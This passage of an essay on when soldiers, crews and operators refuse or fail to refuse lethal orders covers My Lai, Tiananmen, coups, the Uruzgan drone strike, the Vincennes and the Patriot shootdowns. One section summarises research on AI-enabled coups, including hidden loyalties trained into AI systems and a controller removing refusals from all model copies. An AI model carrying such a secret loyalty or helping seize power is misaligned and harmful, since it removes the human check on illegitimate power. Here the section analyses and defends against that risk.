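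Several soldiers refused. Robert Maples testified at Calley's trial that Calley wanted him to use his machine gun on the prisoners at the ditch and that he refused, according to the testimony reprinted by Famous Trials. How much courage this took is unclear. According to Digital History, Calley aimed his own weapon at Maples, but Time's trial coverage reported that Maples admitted Calley had not ordered him to fire. When Calley told James Dursi to shoot, Dursi answered "I can't" and "I won't", according to the prosecutor's closing argument.

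The refusals at the ditch did not stop the killing, because Calley and Private Paul Meadlo were already firing into it. In *Paul Meadlo, Witness for the Prosecution*, Meadlo described the two of them standing above the ravine and shooting down on automatic. Maples remembered Meadlo "firing and crying". Time's *My Lai* reported that another private stopped firing his machine gun into a group of 20 people and refused Calley's order to resume, so Calley took the gun and fired it himself. Michael Bernhardt, who had also refused to take part, told the magazine he felt guilty because he had stood back and let it happen.

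Many more men in the company committed no crime that day. None of them reported what the others had done, and Medina told his men afterwards not to discuss it.

Orders restrained the soldiers more than conscience did. The 2nd Platoon stopped promptly when ordered to at about 9.20. The 1st Platoon went on until perhaps 10.30, when the order came again, and by then it had finished its sweep of the hamlet. A second company, Bravo, landed nearby the same morning, and one of its platoons may have killed as many as 90 people in another hamlet. The rest of the company had a fairly strong motive for revenge, having just lost an officer to a mine and had seven men wounded, but it searched a settlement, questioned the inhabitants and harmed nobody. Several witnesses said that Bravo's captain had continually stressed the safety of civilians. His influence evidently did not reach the platoon operating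 alone across the river, so command cannot explain everything, but soldiers from one task force seem unlikely to have differed so much in their natural resistance to killing.

### Why Thompson's crew could intervene

Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying a scout helicopter low over the hamlet with two crewmen, Lawrence Colburn and Glenn Andreotta. He landed several times to help the wounded and try to stop the killing. On one landing he saw soldiers approaching a bunker where villagers were hiding. He walked to the entrance, coaxed the people out and stayed between them and an American lieutenant. He radioed a friend circling above in a gunship and asked him to land and fly the villagers out. Time reported that 15 children were rescued from the bunker, but later accounts give different numbers and include adults.

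Some retellings exaggerate the confrontation. CBS News reported that Thompson ordered Colburn to train his machine gun on the American soldiers, and according to Digital History, he told his gunner to fire on any American who interfered. Colburn remembered pointing the muzzle straight at the ground so that nobody would misunderstand. He caught one soldier's eye and waved, and the man waved back.

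Thompson had several advantages over Maples and Dursi. He belonged to an aviation unit, so Calley was not his commander and he did not have to live with the infantrymen. His two crewmen agreed with him. From the air he could see that nobody was shooting at the Americans and that the dead were mostly women, children and old men. Most importantly, he could have people flown out, whereas Maples could only refuse to fire his machine gun, which left the killers with other guns.

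Not everyone who saw the operation from the air responded in the same way. Colonel Oran Henderson, the brigade commander, also flew over it that morning. He reported seeing six to eight dead civilians, and later carried out what the Peers inquiry called little more than a pretence of an investigation. Distance from the victims cannot explain why the responses differed either. The soldiers closest to the victims were the ones killing them, the opposite of what Milgram and Grossman would lead one to expect.

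Thompson also reported what he had seen. His report probably did not end the massacre, although popular accounts often credit it with doing so. According to the times in Famous Trials, he got back to base and told his commander shortly before noon, after the orders to stop had gone out. His earlier complaints over the radio may have had some influence. That afternoon, the division commander cancelled an order to send troops back to count the dead. Thompson's report reached division headquarters only later. The Army awarded him a medal for rescuing the children, but apparently did not ask whom they were hiding from. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, fellow officers shunned him as a turncoat for years before he and his crew received the Soldier's Medal.

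### Leipzig and Beijing, 1989

At Józefów and My Lai, a handful of willing men could do all the killing, so a refusal did little to hinder it. Suppressing a mass protest takes thousands of soldiers and police, so refusals by a minority might have more effect.

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, past several thousand police, soldiers and factory militiamen, none of whom fired. Four months earlier the Chinese army had killed hundreds of protesters, and possibly far more. East Germany's leaders had publicly approved of the killings, and many marchers expected the same in Leipzig.

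The decision not to shoot came from above the soldiers, though people often tell this as a story of soldiers who refused. *The Collapse* (2014), by the historian Mary Elise Sarotte, reconstructs the evening. As the crowd grew, Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, the party's second-in-command, promised to call back. With the march approaching and no answer, Hackenberg told his forces to hold back and act only in self-defence. Krenz called with his approval after the danger had passed. Some militiamen had failed to turn up, and officials had reason to wonder whether the others would obey. That doubt may have protected the crowd as much as an open mutiny would have, but this is hard to prove because nobody gave the men in the street an order they could refuse.

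Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best formations. In May 1989 he refused to lead it into Beijing to enforce martial law, as *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Andrew Jacobs and Chris Buckley, New York Times, 2014) recounts. The authorities arrested and later imprisoned him, and appointed another commander. The 38th entered Beijing without him on the night of 3 June and did some of the worst killing.

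The first attempt to bring troops into the city, on 20 May, had failed when residents surrounded the convoys, fed the soldiers and argued with them. China's leaders pulled the troops back, waited two weeks and assembled a much larger force from many different armies. This allowed them to go ahead even if some soldiers refused, an option Hackenberg did not have with a crowd outside and one evening to decide.

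### When troops defect

In *Nonviolent Revolutions* (2011), the sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared three unarmed uprisings that succeeded, in East Germany, Chile and the Philippines, with three that failed, in China, Panama and Kenya. The clearest difference was that troops or their commanders withdrew support from the ruler in the successful uprisings and stayed loyal in the others. In a 2013 article on Egypt, Bahrain and Syria, she found that soldiers were more likely to stay loyal to a government that paid them well, seemed likely to survive, and had recruited them from its own religious or ethnic community. Bahrain's Sunni rulers kept Shia citizens out of the army almost entirely, and the army did not defect when mostly Shia crowds protested in 2011.

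Six cases are too few to rule out other causes. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones, and defections by security forces made success considerably more likely. Some defections are a result of the campaign's success, however, because soldiers desert governments that are about to lose. In a 2018 study of about 300 uprisings since 1955, Chenoweth and Evan Perkoski found that governments carried out mass killings far less often against nonviolent movements, and that movements which won over soldiers were among the safest.

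None of this research measures conscience directly. A soldier who will not fire on a crowd may pity the people in it, think his sister could be among them, or expect the next government to put him on trial. His motive makes no difference to the crowd that day, but it matters for predicting what the same army will do next time. Egypt's army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak from protesters in 2011. In August 2013, after the army had taken power, Egyptian security forces killed at least 817 people while clearing one protest camp in Cairo, by Human Rights Watch's count.

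### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a ruler who no longer needs soldiers is more dangerous. Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed other people to do the fighting, the policing and the paperwork, and those people can refuse, stall or reveal the plan. Once AI systems can do that work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might be able to seize power with the help of a very small group.

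The report describes three ways this could happen. The systems could be openly loyal to whoever leads the institution and obey that person more reliably than any human staff would. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into them that would persist as they spread through the government and the armed forces. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons. Davidson and his colleagues want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with coups, to audit the systems for secret loyalties, and to make sure no single person controls them. They think established democracies are also at risk.

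Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, adopted the same reasoning in its January 2026 constitution, which describes how it wants the models to think and behave. Anthropic writes that people grabbing power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and it calls this need a natural check. It asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that such attempts require. Just as "a human soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution might not fully apply to a model built for an army, because it covers Anthropic's general-access models and the company acknowledged that some models it trains for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

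The best historical support for the argument comes from attempted coups. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow called on the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, troops entered the National Assembly but did not drag out its members, who voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April and gave part of the credit for the quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively. Yoon's plan depended on speed, so their slowness was enough to make it fail.

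Józefów and My Lai look like counterexamples, since people refused in both places and the killing went on. What separates them from Moscow and Seoul is how easily someone could replace the men who refused. Suppose a plot calls on 20 units, and each has a 15% chance of refusing, the middle of Browning's range for individual policemen. (The number is only for illustration, since a coup is a very different request.)

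| Units the plotters need, out of 20 | Chance of getting enough, if each unit decides independently | Chance of getting enough, if all 20 decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 4% | 85% |
| 16 | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 85% |

If all 20 units are essential and each has a 15% chance of refusing, the plot will almost certainly fail, because the chance that every unit obeys is only about 4% (0.85^20). If the plotters can spare four units, they will probably succeed, and if they can spare ten, the refusals hardly matter. Beijing's leaders had more armies than they needed. Real units also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. One conspicuous refusal may prompt many more, or the commander may be replaced, as Xu was, and his example may deter others from refusing.

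The last column is closer to a force run by copies of one AI model, because the copies would tend to respond alike to the same order. Plotters who need everyone to comply would much prefer such a force to human units. But if one unit refused, calling on another would not help, because it would refuse too. A model that reliably refused illegal orders would be harder to work around than the policemen at Józefów, at least 80% of whom complied. However, whoever controls the training could remove that refusal from every copy at once, while China's leaders took two weeks to find troops who would go in.

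## The drone crew at Uruzgan in 2010

On 21 February 2010, Americans watched video of three vehicles crossing the mountains of Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. Unlike the policemen at Józefów, who knew that the people in front of them were unarmed, they had to judge from the video who was inside. They decided the vehicles carried a Taliban force, and the strike that followed killed civilians. The crew of the Predator drone that filmed the vehicles was in no danger at an air base in Nevada, and had hours of footage and analysts to consult. If fear is the usual reason people shoot too soon, this crew should have been unusually restrained.

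The case is also unusually well documented. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US Army produced a file of about 2,000 pages, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) called these documents the only public record of an armed drone crew's work during a live operation.

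### Who was watching

At about 3 a.m. a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls telling insurgents to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, an AC-130 gunship detected vehicles driving towards the village.

The Army captain who commanded the ground force had an air controller beside him, who directed the aircraft by radio. At 04:55 the controller told the gunship "those vehicles are bad" and said they would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. The only link between the vehicles and the intercepted calls was that the vehicles were in the area. The controller first planned to have the gunship fire in front of them to hold them off. When the gunship's crew asked whether the Predator could take a look, he put off the warning fire, hoping the drone's better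 camera would find weapons and justify destroying the vehicles. The warning fire might have turned the travellers back unharmed.

The Predator crew, a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence coordinator, began watching at about 05:10. A civilian contractor in Florida led a team of video analysts. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011), she had no direct line to the captain. She typed her team's observations into a chat system, the crew read them in Nevada, and the pilot chose what to radio to the controller. The captain decided to strike, and two Kiowa helicopters attacked at 08:46.

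### Children, rifles and a turn to the west

The geographer Derek Gregory put the night's messages in order in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations. Early on, the camera operator noticed cold spots on the passengers' chests. The pilot said such men wrapped their weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them, and so treated the lack of a visible rifle as a sign that one was hidden.

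At 05:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles. The camera operator swore, asked where, and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to report children but not a rifle. Two minutes later the analysts reported two children, and the pilot told the controller there were "two possible children", along with a possible rifle. He later explained to McHale that the crew added "possible" when they were unsure of a report. But at 05:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle, he radioed a "potential use of human shields" without asking the analysts.

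The passengers stopped to pray at 06:17, and the camera operator took this as another sign that they were Taliban. During the stop, the crew and the analysts identified weapons, but they were mistaken. The captain still chose to wait, but he wanted the vehicles to come closer so that he could destroy them all together.

Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets that the controller had not wanted flew over, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller thought the vehicles might be trying to flank his force or to avoid it. At 07:10 the lead analyst wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The intelligence coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed the analyst's assessment to the controller.

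At 07:38 the pilot reported the analysts' latest count, 21 military-age males, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, the pilot radioed "early teens", and the analysts agreed to "adolescents". The controller answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". The lead analyst later told McHale that the children had looked 7 to 13, but the controller heard only the older end of that range. Holder points out that the word for the children changed in those two minutes although nothing on the ground had.

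Holder argues that the crew were so occupied with meeting the requirements for a lawful strike that they never seriously asked whether the passengers were insurgents. He does not accuse them of knowingly targeting civilians. If he is right, the crew failed partly because they did not identify the passengers accurately, but their wish to attack also influenced what they saw. One of them said a truck "would make a beautiful target", and the pilot hoped the passengers would drown while fording a river.

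### The strike and the dead

By 08:30 the captain believed the Taliban were surrounding him. He had new intercepts, and his outposts reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. The lieutenant leading the helicopters thought the vehicles would take at least a couple of hours. An officer at the Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar measured the distance at 12.8 km.

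The helicopter crews had their own reasons to hurry. The captain had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but by the time the request reached the crews, it described troops already in contact with the enemy. Their briefing also mentioned heavy weapons, which the Predator crew had looked for but not found.

The Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* reports that the helicopter crews stopped shooting after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. This is the clearest act of restraint on record by anyone in a position to fire, but it came when the crews could see whom they were attacking, after people had already been hit.

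Most of the passengers were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted, and they were travelling together for safety. They included students, shopkeepers and people on their way to see a doctor. Elders from their villages named 23 dead, while the US military's internal inquiries identified 15 or 16, by Holder's account. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's announcement, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gave "up to 23" killed and 12 injured. The Army made 23 compensation payments for deaths.

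### Who urged caution

Several people did question the case for attacking, but none of them could stop the strike directly.

| Who | What they said | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts in Florida, from 05:36 | There were children with the vehicles | The pilot added "possible"; the controller thought young teenagers could be fighters |
| Lead analyst, 07:10 | The vehicles were leaving and were too far away to be flanking | The intelligence coordinator disputed it and the pilot did not pass it on |
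| Deputy commander at Special Forces headquarters in Bagram, about 08:20 | The captain was right to wait until the vehicles came within sight | His superior, Colonel Gus Benton, rejected this |
| Military lawyer in Kandahar, after 08:20 | Nothing in the video showed hostile intent | Officers agreed to stop and search the vehicles, but the captain did not know |

Benton had walked into the operations centre and asked, "Have we dropped?" He believed the vehicles were still approaching Khod, although he had not looked at a map and the video display showed their direction. He called Kandahar, where the commander, Lieutenant Colonel Petit, understood that Benton wanted a strike, but Petit's staff sided with the lawyer. Another unit offered Apache helicopters that could force the vehicles to stop, ideally without shooting, and Petit accepted.

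Petit's staff were in effect on the loop, but they did not know that an attack was about to happen and thought they had time. To reach the captain, they would have had to send a chat message to Nevada, where the pilot would radio the controller to have the captain switch on his satellite phone. The captain said he had reported between 08:20 and 08:30 that he was about to attack, but investigators could not confirm this because the messages they had from him stopped at 06:50. An officer on duty in Kandahar insisted that he would have stopped the strike had he known.

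The lawyer's objection also looks firmer when summarized than in his testimony. He told investigators that he had seen no hostile intent, but that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times".

### The verdict on the crew

McHale concluded that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He called their reporting inaccurate and unprofessional and attributed it to a desire to use lethal force. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* reports that one of his investigators counted 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm a good target, and 13 in which they altered the analysts' assessments to fit. The crew's commanding officer replied that they had voiced their frustration only among themselves, and that the controller had been leaning towards a strike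 before the crew arrived.

He was right about the controller, but the transcript makes the comparison somewhat unfair. It includes everything the Predator crew said to one another, but only what the controller and the others said to them over the radio. If it also included the talk around the captain in Khod, the crew might not look like the keenest people involved. But the pilot also did not pass on the lead analyst's assessment that the vehicles were not flanking, so the captain had to decide without it. A separate Air Force inquiry found that the pilot "acted responsibly" by reporting the vehicles' positions and leaving the captain to decide whether they were flanking.

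The pilot told investigators that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force was "the most conservative call", because it kept the Americans on the ground safe. An investigator who had commanded a brigade took "conservative" to mean not firing. The crew had no reason to fear for themselves, but their fear for the soldiers at Khod pushed them toward firing, as fear for their own lives would have. Arkin's argument that a machine can wait because it has no life to protect therefore does not fully apply to remote crews, who may feel responsible for other people's lives.

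McHale found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of an order by General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, to reduce harm to civilians. This is the kind of case Shany and Shereshevsky have in mind, where a person could use less force than the rules allow. The lawyer and Petit's staff chose less force, but the captain had the authority and chose to attack. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. McHale could not discipline the Air Force crew.

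### Crews that hold back

Remote crews sometimes stop attacks. The Hellfire missiles that Predators carried follow a laser spot, so the operator can steer one away in its last seconds if a civilian comes into view. Peter Lee's *Reaper Force* (2018), a book based on interviews with British drone crews, includes strikes that crews abandoned because of civilians. These accounts show that remote operators can exercise restraint, but crews choose which stories to tell and may misremember events in their own favor. The commander of the AC-130 told McHale's team that without other intelligence he would not have considered the vehicles a threat. That reluctance does not appear in the radio transcript, as Geographical Imaginations notes.

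Crews in the air have also objected. In September 2009, two American F-15 pilots over Kunduz saw crowds around two fuel tankers the Taliban had hijacked. They proposed flying low to scatter the people, but the German commander on the ground overruled them, and the bombs killed somewhere between 60 and more than 140 civilians. The pilots lacked the authority to insist, though they had reluctance and information that the Predator crew did not, even though both crews were watching on screens.

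Surveys of drone crews mostly measure mental health. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, surveyed 1,084 operators and found that 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. This is evidence against the idea that killing by video means nothing to those who do it. But, as with the Norwegian veterans, suffering afterwards does not show how often the operators held back. Even Grossman wrote that he had found nobody who refused to kill an enemy visible only through an instrument such as a remote camera.

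Orders may have done more than individual reluctance to limit civilian casualties. In the year after McChrystal's order of July 2009, civilian casualties attributed to American and allied forces fell by 28%, and deaths from airstrikes fell by more than a third, though other changes in the war could explain some of this. Orders can also reduce restraint. Connecting Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* drew on more than two dozen interviews with drone pilots, military lawyers and air controllers to describe how rules became looser during the 2019 campaign in Helmand.

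### Kabul, and the missing denominator

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an American drone strike destroyed a car belonging to Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the military expected another attack. Observers had followed the car for about eight hours before the strike. According to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar, the family counted ten civilian dead, while officials acknowledged three and still maintained that they had prevented an attack. Within days the Pentagon admitted that it had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

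The Air Force inspector general blamed the Kabul strike on confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. He said the video showed a child two minutes before the launch, but that only someone looking for a child would have noticed. The people running that strike missed the child, whereas the analysts at Uruzgan had seen children and reported them. Long observation did not prevent either mistake, because the watchers interpreted what they saw as the threat they expected.

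Neither case shows how often crews make such mistakes. Investigators opened both because civilians had died, so strikes that crews called off are missing. A single disaster, however thoroughly documented, could come from crews that stop 90 of every 100 wrongful strikes commanders propose or from crews that stop only ten. Holder suspects that the conduct at Uruzgan was common, because the investigators treated much of it as normal. That is a reason to look at other transcripts, but armed forces have not released them.

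Weapon counts don't measure a drone crew's restraint. Coalition aircraft released 5,102 bombs and missiles in Afghanistan in 2010, 278 of them from drones, but the 278 would not include the Uruzgan strike because helicopters fired the missiles. Geographical Imaginations reports that a study of military records from 2010 and 2011 found drone strikes ten times as likely as strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties. However, the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, and both had human crews, so the comparison does not show how much restraint a crew adds.

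## Air-defence crews: the Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and a test at West Point

The Predator crew over Uruzgan had more than three hours to study people who could not hurt them. An air-defence crew may have less than a minute, and often believes it is under attack. Nearly everything the crew knows about the object on its screen comes from a computer. In 1988 the computers on an American cruiser held accurate data about an Iranian airliner, but the crew believed something else and shot it down. In 2003 the computers of American Patriot batteries misclassified two friendly jets as enemy missiles, and the people in charge did not stop the batteries from firing.

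### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry. The Pentagon released his report, with his superiors' comments, as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988). The ship's combat system, Aegis, connects a powerful radar to computers and displays. Its tapes recorded the airliner's flight second by second, so Fogarty could compare the ship's data with what the crew remembered.

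| | What the Aegis tapes show | What members of the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet at launch | Descending; several recalled about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Only Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, with a code the ship linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide civil airway | Off the usual airliner track and turning to attack |

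The crew's belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a mistaken transponder reading. A transponder answers a radio query with a code that helps a ship tell friends from enemies. The Vincennes's identification supervisor aimed his query at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but his device did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he left it pointing near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague soon put that label on the large screens.

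The crewman who relayed tactical information then began calling out that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists advising Fogarty suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts information that contradicts what he already believes is happening. One supervisor clearly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team found that figure on the tapes, but it was recorded 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

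The captain, Will Rogers, relied on an experienced air-warfare adviser, who passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking them against the console in front of him. The adviser told investigators he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The large screens could not display altitude, and Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and equipment fell off the desks. He had known about the aircraft for about four minutes when he decided to fire. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute for the decision itself.

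Rogers had held back once. He had told his superior that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. At that distance his adviser asked to fire, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Another officer had already called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge him. He waited less than two minutes, and the false reports of a descent came during that time. The airliner's pilots did not reply to radio warnings. Fogarty thought they were probably too busy with air traffic control to monitor the civil distress frequency, and he found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

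The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew thought the aircraft was a regular pilgrim flight. Their captain judged it no threat because of its distance from his ship, its lack of radar emissions, earlier flights and what he knew of an F-14's ability to attack ships. He could therefore dismiss the danger without knowing it was an airliner. But the aircraft was not heading towards the Sides, which, unlike the Vincennes, was not fighting gunboats.

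Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports had mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was unidentified and approaching, had not answered, and could have attacked from its true altitude. Both defended the decision to fire, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. They were judging their own forces, but the tapes contradict the crew's reports regardless of their verdict.

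### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

Some accounts say that Aegis recognised the airliner and the crew overruled it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats this claim as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's sound advice. The published investigation does not support the claim. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this decision was still left to human judgement.

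The radar operators could not tell how large an aircraft was. When the Airbus crossed the coast, an operator labelled it unknown and assumed to be an enemy. Its transponder signal was consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft could send a similar one, so the signal could not confirm that it was one.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Correct information was available, and someone with time to look at it could have seen that the aircraft was climbing. But the display system kept no recoverable record of what Rogers and his adviser had called up on their own consoles, so we cannot say that they saw the correct altitude and rejected it.

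The Vincennes is a poor example of algorithm aversion for another reason. The adviser trusted a colleague's voice over a console he had not checked, but the original mistake came from trusting a different device too readily. As in Uruzgan and Kabul, the crew saw the threat they expected.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the computer itself made the mistaken classification. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains its two operating modes. The operator has to authorise an attack in semi-automatic mode (in the loop) but can only stop one in automatic mode (on the loop).

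Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where a mistaken classification is more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told units not to use automatic mode. But people have too little time to control each step of intercepting a ballistic missile, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army was confident that the automatic mode worked.

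A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, so the crew thought it was attacking them. The Tornado's descent met the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might use.

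Other safeguards had failed. The Tornado's encrypted transponder did not respond, probably because it had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew had little information about other aircraft nearby.

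The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The British inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry said the battery was operating "autonomously", by which it meant that the battery had no direct links to headquarters. The Ministry of Defence said the crew launched the missile but did not specify the operating mode.

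Automatic mode clearly mattered in the second shootdown, later in the invasion. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could remain in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people a chance to check again. Then radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the non-existent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

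The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. In semi-automatic mode, his order would not have launched anything until an operator authorised it. He wanted to wait, but because of the added safeguard, his order to get ready caused a launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He does not say how many seconds were available, but says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask a higher headquarters for permission.

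### How a crew learns to trust too much

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong guidance from a machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Shooting down the Tornado was an error of commission. The F/A-18 is a less clear case, because the tactical director was not trying to follow a recommendation to fire.

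Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the operators' automation bias to earlier decisions about design, training and staffing. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but little of this information reached the crews. The Army's training emphasised set drills and taught crews to react fast and trust the system without question. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

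Crews could easily trust Patriot because it was usually right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas it was defending. At least eight of the interceptions succeeded, and the ninth probably did. In the same 30 days, the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and American Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

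The share of firings at friendly aircraft was much worse. American batteries carried out 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of their targets were friendly. Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare misclassification could account for a large share of the alarms. An operator who knew only that Patriot almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile would put too much trust in an alarm. (Neither figure includes any false alarms on which crews held their fire.)

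Greater accuracy can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. After years of correct alarms, an operator has little practice at noticing a false one. Hawley quotes a general who described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

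But a crew can't simply learn to hesitate, because nine of the 11 targets were real missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units didn't fire again in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles arrived. If one had, people might have died while the crew waited for permission. Hawley warned that operators who trust automation too little can also fail, especially when many missiles arrive together. Such a failure would be closer to algorithm aversion than anything the crew of the Vincennes did.

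### Ten aircraft at West Point

We can learn a great deal about particular crews from these disasters, but not how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues measured this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an enemy.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and published it in 2024. They found that automation bias varied with experience of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little tend to be overconfident. People with more experience matched their trust more closely to the system's accuracy. For the comparison with the cadets, the researchers used only the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had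 attended university.

Each participant first learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder. They had seven or ten seconds to identify each one, with some of its features obscured. They answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice was right. In some rounds participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

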